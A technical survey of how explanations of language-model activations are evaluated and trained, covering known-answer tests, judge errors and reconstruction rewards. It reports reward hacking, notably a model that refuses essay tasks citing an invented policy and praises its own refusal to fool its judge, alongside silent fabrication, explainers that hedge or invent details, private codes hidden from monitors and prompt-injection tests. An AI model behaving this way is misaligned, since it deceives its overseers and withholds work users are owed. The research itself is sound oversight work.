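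#### Whether a hint changed the answer

For the hint test, Bazzani and Mossing asked each question five times with the misleading hint and five times without it. They kept a question only if the model gave the same answer in at least four of the five runs. They counted the hint as influential if the model chose the marked option with it and answered correctly without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave the same wrong answer with and without it.

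The test matches the two groups for difficulty. Otherwise, the second group would contain harder questions, and a judge could do well by recognising them. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar black squares but measured whether explanations reported that the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. The newer test concerns what the model would have done without the hint.

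*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows how much a shortcut can inflate scores on such a test. It compared cases where a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer with cases where the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The hints that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to the right one. On one set of exam questions, a rule that called every wrong hint influential therefore reached an AUC of 0.82 without using any information about the model.

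When the comparison included only hints towards wrong options, the NLA explanations did not help an LLM judge. None of the 465 explanations at the chosen position mentioned a hint. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, reached an AUC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.96) on exam questions where the shortcut was useless.

Bazzani and Mossing's explanation for their flat hint scores is that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The probe result suggests that, in a similar task, the activations did contain this information and the NLA left it out. The two studies used different models, hints and token positions, so both explanations could be right.

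#### Silent fabrication

In the fabrication test, Qwen3-8B has to look up an identifier, find a citation or check a status, but can't get the information it needs. Bazzani and Mossing kept the tasks where it reliably made up a result across 24 runs and did not admit it. They averaged the activations around the made-up value and sampled 48 explanations of the average. Phrases such as "mock license records" counted as signs that the model represented the result as false.

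With a false-positive rate of about 1%, a successful detection is hard to attribute to the judge's imagination, provided that the transcripts without fabrication look equally artificial. The same rate could still produce too many false alarms in a search through ordinary transcripts. If one transcript in 100 contained a fabrication and the method flagged 20% of those, checking one explanation from each of 10,000 transcripts would produce 20 correct flags and 99 false ones. The scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

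#### Where the judge still matters

A known answer helps only if it answers the question the judge has to decide. Bazzani and Mossing also applied their NLA to 4,913 mathematics problems with known solutions. The judge had to decide whether an explanation named a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula". Nobody knew which technique the model had used, so this test again depends on plausibility.

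The wording of the judge's question can also cause problems. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injections, which are planted instructions meant to divert a model from its task. On one dataset, a judge classified explanations as being about the attack 13 to 66 times as often for tokens inside the planted instruction as for tokens outside it.

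On another dataset, Tensor Trust, the judge answered yes for 68% to 86% of all tokens, but less often for tokens inside the attack than for those outside it. The prompts in that dataset tell the model to protect an access code, so explanations of a model that was just obeying could also get a yes. Without knowing where each attack was, a reader could have mistaken the high rate for success.

### Controls for where the answer came from

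A correct answer shows that an explainer works only if the explainer could not have got the answer more easily elsewhere. Li and colleagues compared their fine-tuned activation reader with a text-only baseline. The baseline matched the reader with Llama 3.1 8B and beat it with Ministral 8B, another small open model (68% against 61%). Techniques that put activations into words, which Li and colleagues call verbalisation methods, can therefore pass these benchmarks without access to the target model's internals.

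To remove this shortcut, Li and colleagues trained target models on facts about people who don't exist. They made three versions of the data and asked, among other things, for each person's country:

- When the attributes fitted the names, as when a person with an Italian name comes from Italy, the activation reader was right 72% of the time and the text-only baseline 36%.
- When the researchers shuffled the attributes, so that names gave no clue, the two scored 3% and 2%.
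- When the names and attributes were themselves made up, both scored zero.

The 72% is therefore weak evidence of what the target model had learned. When the activation reader received activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, apparently because it was guessing from the names.

Li and colleagues then reversed the setup by teaching the explainer about the made-up people and having it read activations from a model that had never encountered them. A faithful explainer would have scored zero, but this one gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

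The zero in the third version is a somewhat harsh measure of the explainer, because the facts may have been hard to extract. In a larger version of that dataset, with at most ten possible values per attribute, even a probe trained on the activations scored only 18% to 38%. The study also used small models and explainers that predate activation oracles and NLAs, so its controls may be more useful today than its scores.

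#### The same text with different activations

A text-only baseline shows whether the text was enough to answer the question, but not whether the explainer relied on it. Evaluators can test for reliance by keeping the tokens identical and changing the context they come from, as Jakkli and colleagues did with their neutral fragments.

Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each of the four open models with released NLAs, one to hide "moon", one to hide "ship" and one to hide "snow". They did not retrain the NLAs before applying them to the copies. All three copies received the same user message with the same formatting around it, and no prompt contained any of the three words.

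In this shared text, the explanations named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because it would give the same answer for all three copies. The rate for another copy's word also measures how often an explanation names a word by luck.

#### A lineup of rival accounts

Explanations can depend on the activation and still get the details wrong. To test for this, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a lineup. A language model writes a short true account of one aspect of a conversation, then makes up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims in each. For example, if the true account is that a user wants a lasagne recipe for six people, a false version might replace the lasagne with a curry. A judge reads the NLA explanation, but not the conversation,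 and picks the account that the explanation supports.

The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, with ties counting as half, so random choice gives 0.5. But a judge can do better than that without a useful explanation. All the rivals are edits of the true account, so the true one may stand out as the version the others resemble. The study measures this by giving the judge an explanation from a different conversation and calls the resulting score the floor. The benefit of the right explanation is

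gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 12% of the possible improvement over the floor (0.052 / 0.437). For Gemma 3 12B, it was about 25%. The same judge gained over 99% when it read the conversation itself, so the lineups were solvable. When the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 using the Qwen explanations. The explanations usually let the judge identify the conversation but helped it little in choosing between similar accounts of it.

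This is a demanding test for one explanation of one activation near the end of a conversation. The NLA has no information about which details the accounts will disagree on, so it may describe others. An activation oracle could in principle answer questions about the disputed details, but the study gave it only the prompt "Describe this text." Its 19% gain on Gemma therefore doesn't measure how well an oracle can do when asked about those details directly.

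The lineup also depends on a judge, because a language model first had to confirm that each rival was false. When that model compared two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. The study therefore kept a rival only if the model rejected it in both positions.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Secret words and planted hints cover a narrow range of behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and tested its causes. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out odd behaviour, edits the prompt in ways that might change that behaviour, and runs the target model again.

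In one case, Gemma 3 27B claimed that a function called `randomNum` would give numbers from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. Most of these errors were caused by the function's misleading parameter names, "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

Each such experiment provides a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out the cases in between, so random variation is unlikely to decide a label. The false claims are not easy to reject, because each concerns a cause that Opus had considered worth testing. After filtering, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained, roughly half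 of them true.

The test measures whether explanations help a predictor anticipate these results. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In three other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with feature descriptions. It did no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone. When the researchers varied the number of calls and token positions, the change in AUC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero.

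The result held with Qwen3-8B as the target model and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. Language models still decided whether each response showed the behaviour and which claims were clear enough to keep. But none graded an explanation, and the result was the same with the unfiltered claims.

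#### Why the tools didn't help

The predictor did use the tools, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the `randomNum` case, the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor recognise that the names were misleading. In other cases, the output misled the predictor or left out the key point.

The outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already contained both. The predictor needed to know how they were connected. An LLM judge found that the outputs explicitly said the edited part caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack this information or current tools fail to report it. Nobody knows how much a perfect tool could improve on the transcript-only predictor,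 since some results may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

The result is strong evidence against relying on these tools to establish why a model did something, but weaker evidence about other uses. The accompanying post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, notes that most behaviours in the test were fairly simple, such as a coding mistake. In its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, Anthropic applies the same tools to more complex behaviour and often makes claims about what a model believed.

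But such claims often imply a cause. If an explanation suggests that a model considered its bypass of a permission system legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it considered this illegitimate. The post recommends treating such causal claims as suggestive. It also notes that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

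### Getting more from noisy answers

Known answers can also reveal useful information in an explainer that often answers badly. Bauer and colleagues recommend ranking yes-or-no cases by the difference between the oracle's logits (the raw scores a model turns into probabilities) for "Yes" and "No". Ranking cases this way is how an oracle with an accuracy of 0.50 on sycophancy could have an AUC of 0.83.

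An invented example shows how accuracy and AUC can differ. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 40%, 30% and 20% in three sycophantic cases, and 25%, 10% and 5% in three non-sycophantic cases. It answers "No" every time, so its accuracy is 50%. But the sycophantic case has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible pairs of a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic case, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Bauer and colleagues also found that AUC depends less than accuracy on the wording of the question.

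Even with a high AUC, this oracle's plain answer about a single case will still be "No". To use the ranking, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off from labelled cases, and a cut-off that works for one kind of prompt may fail for another.

The other aid is to trust only answers on which repeated samples agree. This raised accuracy on the secret-word test from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 283 right answers and 523 wrong ones. It therefore suits someone who needs a few dependable facts and can accept missing most of the right answers.

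Knowing the words also makes it possible to measure the 94.3%. On questions without known answers, agreement shows only that the oracle is consistent. Longer answers are also harder to compare, because a program can match single words but a judge has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### Findings nobody planted

Success with planted secrets may not carry over to behaviour that developed on its own. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a hidden word appears in the explanations but not in the prompt, so an investigator can look for words that don't belong. In CHIVE's cases, an ordinary part of the prompt caused the behaviour and didn't stand out.

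Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues identify another way the usual tests favor oracles. Researchers normally train an oracle on an ordinary model and test it on a copy with an added quirk. Fornasiere and colleagues instead trained oracles on models that already had the quirk, such as a preference for Italian food. These oracles rarely detected it, though they still detected a different quirk, a fixation on submarines. An oracle probably learns to ignore whatever is present throughout its training.

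This was a worst case, because the models showed the quirk fully from the start. But a real model's faults may develop gradually, leaving no clean earlier version to train an oracle on. Results also depend on the prompts. In a similar experiment with secret-word models, no oracle could recover a word from prompts unrelated to the game. In their comparison, Torrielli and colleagues also prompted the models for the secret, which probably made it easier to find.

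The larger omission is anything that nobody thought to plant, because a test with one right answer gives no credit for a different discovery, however important. For example, NLA explanations mentioned Russian before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any, and no answer key contained that finding. Some questions are also poorly suited to this method. In a comment under the CHIVE post, a CHIVE author gives the example of a model that avoids serious harm only because it has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. Checking this would require a scenario that looks real and gives the model a chance to do serious harm, which is very difficult to build.

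Karvonen and colleagues doubt that such discoveries require explainers as often as people assume. They took the four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain odd behaviour, including the Russian replies and the misreported sum. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

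The people who wrote these descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, and Karvonen and colleagues consider identifying the right one the more important skill to improve. They do see a use for explainers in scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual outputs. Testing this would require counting the problems an explainer finds that nobody was looking for, which is hard to score against a list of known answers.

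## Training an explanation model on judge scores, and on reconstruction instead

A judge's mistakes matter more when researchers use its grades to train the explainer. A judge that passes too many vague explanations makes an evaluation less accurate, but in training it also teaches the explainer to write more of them. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built drifted towards what its scorer rated highly merely because it could see the scores, and training applies much stronger pressure. NLAs avoid the judge by rewarding explanations from which a second model can rebuild the activation, but that reward is also imperfect.

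### How a grade becomes an update

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same input, one that the judge preferred (a⁺) and one that it rejected (a⁻). Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, a study of training models on open-ended writing, use this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − β log[π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)])

Here π(a) is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀(a) is the probability an earlier copy gave it, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much departures from the earlier copy count. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

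Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) learns from scores. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe each round in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same input.
2. The judge, or a program, scores each answer.
3. A program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
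4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If a judge passes two of eight explanations, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing explanation has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If the judge passes all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

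Many GRPO runs also subtract a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version. This discourages large changes in how the model writes.

### Random errors and errors tied to style

Suppose a judge passes good explanations at one rate (the true-positive rate, or TPR) and bad ones at another (the false-positive rate, or FPR), and style makes no difference to either. The average reward of a good explanation is then TPR, that of a bad one is FPR, and the gap between them is TPR − FPR. Subtracting the group mean leaves this gap unchanged. After division by the standard deviation, Rad and colleagues get

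advantage gap = (TPR − FPR) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all explanations that pass. The numerator is the same quantity as the denominator of the formula for correcting a pass rate, sensitivity + specificity − 1. If half the explanations are good, a perfect judge gives a gap of 2. A judge that passes 90% of good explanations and 20% of bad ones gives a gap of 1.4, so the signal still points the right way but is 30% weaker.

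Rad and colleagues then derive how the share of bad answers, p, changes during training:

rate of change of p = −η × (TPR − FPR) / √(q(1 − q)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Bad answers become rarer if TPR exceeds FPR, stay equally common if the two are equal and take over if FPR is higher. In experiments that trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python, accuracy rose or fell with the sign of TPR − FPR as predicted. The last factor in the formula also matters for explainers. When nearly every answer is bad, 1 − p is close to zero and training hardly moves, because there are few good answers to reinforce. Even a perfect judge can't teach an explainer to read something that it never reads correctly by chance.

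In this model, random errors affect how long training takes but not its final result. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) agrees that noise weakens the signal, but derives a worse final result as well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect graders, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, but also lower the final result when training has a fixed budget and a KL penalty. Most real runs have both, so random errors often lower their final result.

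The loss in performance can still be small. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. Reversing 20% of groups leaves 60% of the average signal, but the resulting model still scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.9 to +1.8 points.

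The formula no longer applies if the judge's errors depend on something the explainer can change, such as length, tone or vagueness. The explainer can then raise its reward by changing its style, without reading the activation any better. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a certain trigger, such as the symbol that opens a LaTeX formula, made training stall or collapse, depending on the trigger. Wrongly rejecting correct answers, even systematically, only delayed training. This makes sense, because a model can learn to repeat a trick that gets bad answers accepted, but it can't exploit unfair rejections.

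Real judges make errors of both kinds. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with language models that predicted the test results, a 30-billion-parameter judge worked nearly as well as the tests (a best score of 0.871, against 0.900). With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it later fell to 0.652 while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one passed more wrong ones. The experiment had only one run per judge and doesn't establish how the trained model gained its rewards, but grades that rise while quality falls are the usual sign of reward hacking.

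### Why an explainer may learn to hedge

Suppose an explainer can give either a specific answer or a vague one. Its specific answers are right 30% of the time. The judge passes 70% of the right specific answers, 10% of the wrong ones and 50% of the vague ones. The average rewards are

committing: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

hedging: 0.50

Training will therefore favour vague answers. The pass rate would rise from 28% to 50% as the explainer switched to them, and the share of answers that were both specific and right would fall from 30% to zero. DPO would also favour vague answers. If the judge graded one specific and one vague answer to each question, and the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one passed, the vague answer would be preferred in 72% of them.

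This judge would look respectable in a check that used only specific answers, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. But even if it passed every right specific answer and no wrong ones, committing to an answer would score 0.30 on average, still less than the 0.50 for staying vague. The main problem is how often it passes vague answers. At its current accuracy on specific answers, that rate would have to fall below 28% for committing to score higher on average.

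Some hedging is reasonable. The 30% is an average, and an explainer that can tell easy cases from hard ones could commit only on the easy ones. With these pass rates, committing pays when the explainer's chance of being right exceeds two-thirds:

(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.67

A well-calibrated explainer would then be specific where it had extracted information from the model's internals and vague elsewhere, which is useful. But it would also stay vague when a specific answer had a 60% chance of being right, and a researcher looking for hypotheses would probably want those answers.

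A judge that is too lenient toward detailed answers has the opposite effect. If it passed more than about 41% of wrong specific answers, specific answers would score higher on average than hedged ones even at 30% accuracy, and the explainer would learn to invent details confidently. Whether training produces vagueness or hallucination depends on which fault the judge penalizes less.

### Judge rewards for activation oracles

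Bauer and colleagues tried DPO on a fully trained activation oracle, hoping to make it follow instructions better, hallucinate less and be less vague. Training was hard to stabilise and often ended in mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same output whatever the input. They don't describe the collapsed answers. The model may have settled on a stock phrase that the judge often accepts, as in the hedging example, but the collapse could also have come from instability in the training method.

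They then tried GRPO with the five-question rubric that includes the swap test. The oracle improved on some evaluations and got worse on others, and they were not confident that the result was more useful to researchers. They had limited time and say their implementation may not have been the best.

The researchers' forum post calls reinforcement learning with an LLM judge "a bit doomed" for activation oracles, while their paper calls reinforcement learning promising. But both describe the difficulty of getting a judge to reliably tell good oracle answers from bad ones, which the paper calls the central bottleneck. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the judge than about DPO or GRPO.

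*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses DPO, a form of preference training, on a model that puts activations into words, and reports that it was effective with two target models and six kinds of text. The paper reports results as "inversion quality", so some of the gain may come from better text inversion.

### A factuality reward for NLAs

Bazzani and Mossing had more success with a judge. They took three NLAs that had completed 500 iterations of ordinary training and trained each for 50 more with an extra reward for factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 applied the factuality rubric described earlier to groups of eight explanations. If s is an explanation's score from 1 to 9, its total reward was

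reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

The added term ranges from −β to +β. They set β to 0.0213, which made the judge account for about half of the variation in reward. They increased the term's weight gradually over the first 25 iterations, so it was at full weight only for the last 25.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so the 5 in the formula cancels out and only differences between the eight explanations count. Even an inaccurate explanation gets a positive advantage if the judge scores it above the mean. If most of the eight contain several false details, a cautious explanation may easily score above the mean, even though the rubric gives vague truths almost no credit.

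The short run substantially raised the share of checkable claims that were accurate, while vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The NLAs became somewhat less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations, but their scores on the other evaluations did not meaningfully decline. Several of those evaluations have known answers, so the stable scores are good evidence that the explanations had not lost their content.

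In an earlier, less successful attempt, Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training. The explanations then contained fewer false claims, apparently because they became vaguer and more hedged, like the explanation of the Korean language event quoted above.

Length is a likely cause of the different results from the short and long runs with judge reward, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The two runs may have used different rubrics. The paper prints the rubric only for the short run, and says only that the earlier run's reward penalised false claims, without giving its wording or weight. The runs also differed in when the judge's reward began, since the short run started from NLAs that could already describe activations fairly well. Vagueness rose even during the short run, so a slightly longer one might not have been safe.

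The measurements are also weak because Opus 4.8 supplied the reward, checked the claims afterwards and rated the vagueness. An NLA that had learned to exploit the mistakes Opus makes as a judge could do well on all three. Human ratings of even a hundred explanations from before and after the extra training would make the result more convincing.

Claim accuracy is also a ratio, so an explainer can raise it by dropping false claims, adding true ones or saying less overall. Counting true and false claims separately shows which happened. Wu and colleagues counted both in short biographies written by Qwen3-8B, whose facts a program could check against Wikipedia. All three training methods used DPO but got their preferences from different sources.

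| Source of the preferences | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| A model that predicts an overall quality score | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| A check of every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| A check of facts that a critic model suspects | 24.3 | 3.0 |

Checking facts removed most of the errors without reducing the number of correct statements, so the model didn't become vague to avoid mistakes. The critic needed only about a sixth as many checks as the exhaustive method. The result may overstate the benefit of both kinds of checking, because the final evaluation used the same fact-checker as the training. The critic method could be adapted to explanations by having a second model pick the most doubtful claim and checking it against the passage. It would not help with claims about the target model's reasoning, because there is no equivalent of Wikipedia to check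 them against.

### Trained models that deceive stronger judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more capable judge would help on general instructions, such as requests for essays. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller judges. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then used the judges' scores to train three language models with GRPO and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

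Every version of training eventually led to high scores from the judge it used. Scores from gpt-oss-120b varied much more, and how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b when measured beforehand did not predict them.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (maximum 100) | Scores from gpt-oss-120b after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each instruction | 89.7 | Fell |
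| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14B judge, but only training against the 4B judge produced models that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Larger judges without reasoning delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it, and neither did rubrics or a KL penalty. *Checking the Checkers* similarly finds that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicts how useful it is in training. Agreement with human labels is therefore necessary but not enough for a judge used to supply a training reward.

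The high scores in the last two rows were misleading. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then printed a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, praised its own refusal as correct, and made up a policy that forbade the request. They found the same strategy in all of the 100 or so outputs they inspected.

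The judge prompt already contained rules against this kind of manipulation, and further changes aimed at this trick didn't stop it. The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5. The other two language models didn't do as well on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

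None of this involved activations, and nobody has reported an explainer that addresses its judge in this way. The risk is still real because an explanation is free text inside the judge's prompt, and a 2023 test on neuron labels showed that such text can sway the grader. A second LLM judge is not enough to check an explainer trained with the first. In this case, anyone who read a few outputs would have seen the problem immediately.

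### Rewarding reconstruction

NLA training normally has no judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the explainer and the second model, the reconstructor, to make the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression, with the text as its input and the original activation as its target. The explainer can't learn that way because it outputs discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when the reconstructed activation is closer to the original. For the open models, the reinforcement learning method is GRPO, applied to several explanations of the same activation. The explainer and reconstructor both update at every step.

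The result is usually reported as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text. An explainer that starts as a plain copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then train the explainer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. This warm start alone explains about 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.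 With Gemma 3 27B, going from 38% to 71% took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Šekrst and Geld explain that a KL penalty then keeps the explainer's writing close to its style after the warm start. The drawback is that some of what makes an NLA explanation sound like an account of a model's thoughts comes from Opus's guesses about how such accounts should read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases.

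#### Accuracy and readability during training

Explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved, judging by tests with known answers, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction training probably doesn't directly encourage hallucination. In Zhang and Turner's experiment, accuracy fell over the same stage of training. The two groups used different models and grading rules, but neither result suggests that better reconstruction leads to fewer false claims.

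The reward also has no term for writing quality, which probably explains the steady decline described earlier. The researchers took the logarithm of the reconstruction error to limit the effect of unusual activations, and this may have made the decline worse. In informal tests, removing the logarithm gave clearer text at the same level of reconstruction.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that reconstruction can improve while explanations become less useful. All their evaluations improved during the first 100 iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became less informative about mathematical techniques and about the period in which a book was written. Such details may contribute too little to the activation to be worth including in a short text.

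Copying the passage is another way to score well. An NLA's explanations are too short to copy everything, but copying recent words helps a lot. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no explanation, and it explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 80%, and its explanations contained runs of copied text averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The copying didn't noticeably hurt its other scores. An NLA can therefore get a high reconstruction score while doing a good deal of text inversion.

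### An audit of single claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether reconstruction depends on the individual claims in an explanation, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and ordinary web text. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, passed the edited explanation to the reconstructor and measured how much the reconstruction score dropped, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim counted as grounded if the drop exceeded a set threshold.

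The unedited explanations scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% with a looser threshold and 1.6% with a stricter one). Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affected its score, while hiding its content words lowered it drastically. The reconstructor seems to rely on the general subject of the text, so getting a name or number wrong barely lowers the explainer's score.

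The 2% is a lower bound because the test misses many grounded claims. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5%, which is still small. Grounding also depends on the reconstructor. A claim can be true of the activation and make no difference to this particular reconstructor, so the result doesn't mean that 98% of the claims were false.

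The finding is compatible with the earlier one that deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones. That difference was a noisy average across many claims. It can exist even if most individual claims hardly affect reconstruction, and training on the total score does little to correct any one of them.

#### Private codes

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes with known content. In all five runs with standard training, the explainer and the reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, false wording that the reconstructor relied on. As a hypothetical example, the explainer might write "lamp" whenever the scene contained a rug. If the reconstructor learned that "lamp" stood for a rug, it would reconstruct the activation correctly from a false explanation.

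To detect such codes, Dingeto gave the explanations to an independent reconstructor that had not trained with the explainer. In the parts of the text that contained codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden messages in the explanations of their much larger NLAs and found little evidence of any. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow during training. That makes codes based on exact wording or word order unlikely. But a code like the one in the example would survive translation, because the French word for "lamp" still means a lamp. Testing large NLAs with an independently trained reconstructor would check for this kind of code.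 Until someone does, it is unclear whether private codes occur outside small synthetic systems.

#### Rewarding grounding directly

Dingeto tried the obvious fix, which is to reward the explainer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. One method generated many explanations and trained on the best-grounded ones, and the other used GRPO with a grounding score for each clause. Both raised the score they trained on, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement at any threshold. Even with an automatic measure in place of the judge, the explainer had hacked the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, which changed the units that the score counted.

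Changing the target model did work. Dingeto trained it with small additional predictors that kept chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the synthetic scenes, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were really in the passage rose from 6% to 44%, while the model became slightly worse at predicting text. This method helps only with facts that someone chose in advance, and it requires further training of the model under study, so someone auditing a finished model can't use it.

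### What each reward leaves unpenalised

The two rewards miss different faults. The table compares plain reconstruction with a judge that checks explanations against the passage, as in Bazzani and Mossing's short run.

| Fault | Does the factuality judge penalise it? | Does reconstruction penalise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague but true text | Only slightly | Partly, because the reconstructor has less to work with |
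| False detail that the passage contradicts | Yes | Rarely |
| False claim about the model's reasoning | No, because the judge can't check it | Only if it distorts the rebuilt activation |
| Words copied from the passage | No | No, and they can raise the score |
| Private code | Yes, if the passage contradicts the wording | No |
| Text meant to persuade the judge | No | Yes, in effect, because it takes up space |
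| Poor writing | Only if the text is garbled | No |

Combining the rewards makes sense because each covers some of the other's gaps. The reconstruction reward discourages completely general explanations, and the judge reward discourages false details that don't affect reconstruction. This may be why the short run with both rewards turned out well. However, the combined reward still doesn't penalise copying, and it does little to discourage plausible claims about the target model's reasoning.

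Anyone who trains on a judge's scores should first measure how often the judge passes vague explanations, since that rate decided the outcome in the hedging example. During training, it helps to count both correct and false specific claims, because if both counts fall, the explainer is becoming vaguer. Tests with known answers and an independent reconstructor can catch some of the problems these measurements miss, as long as neither becomes part of the reward.
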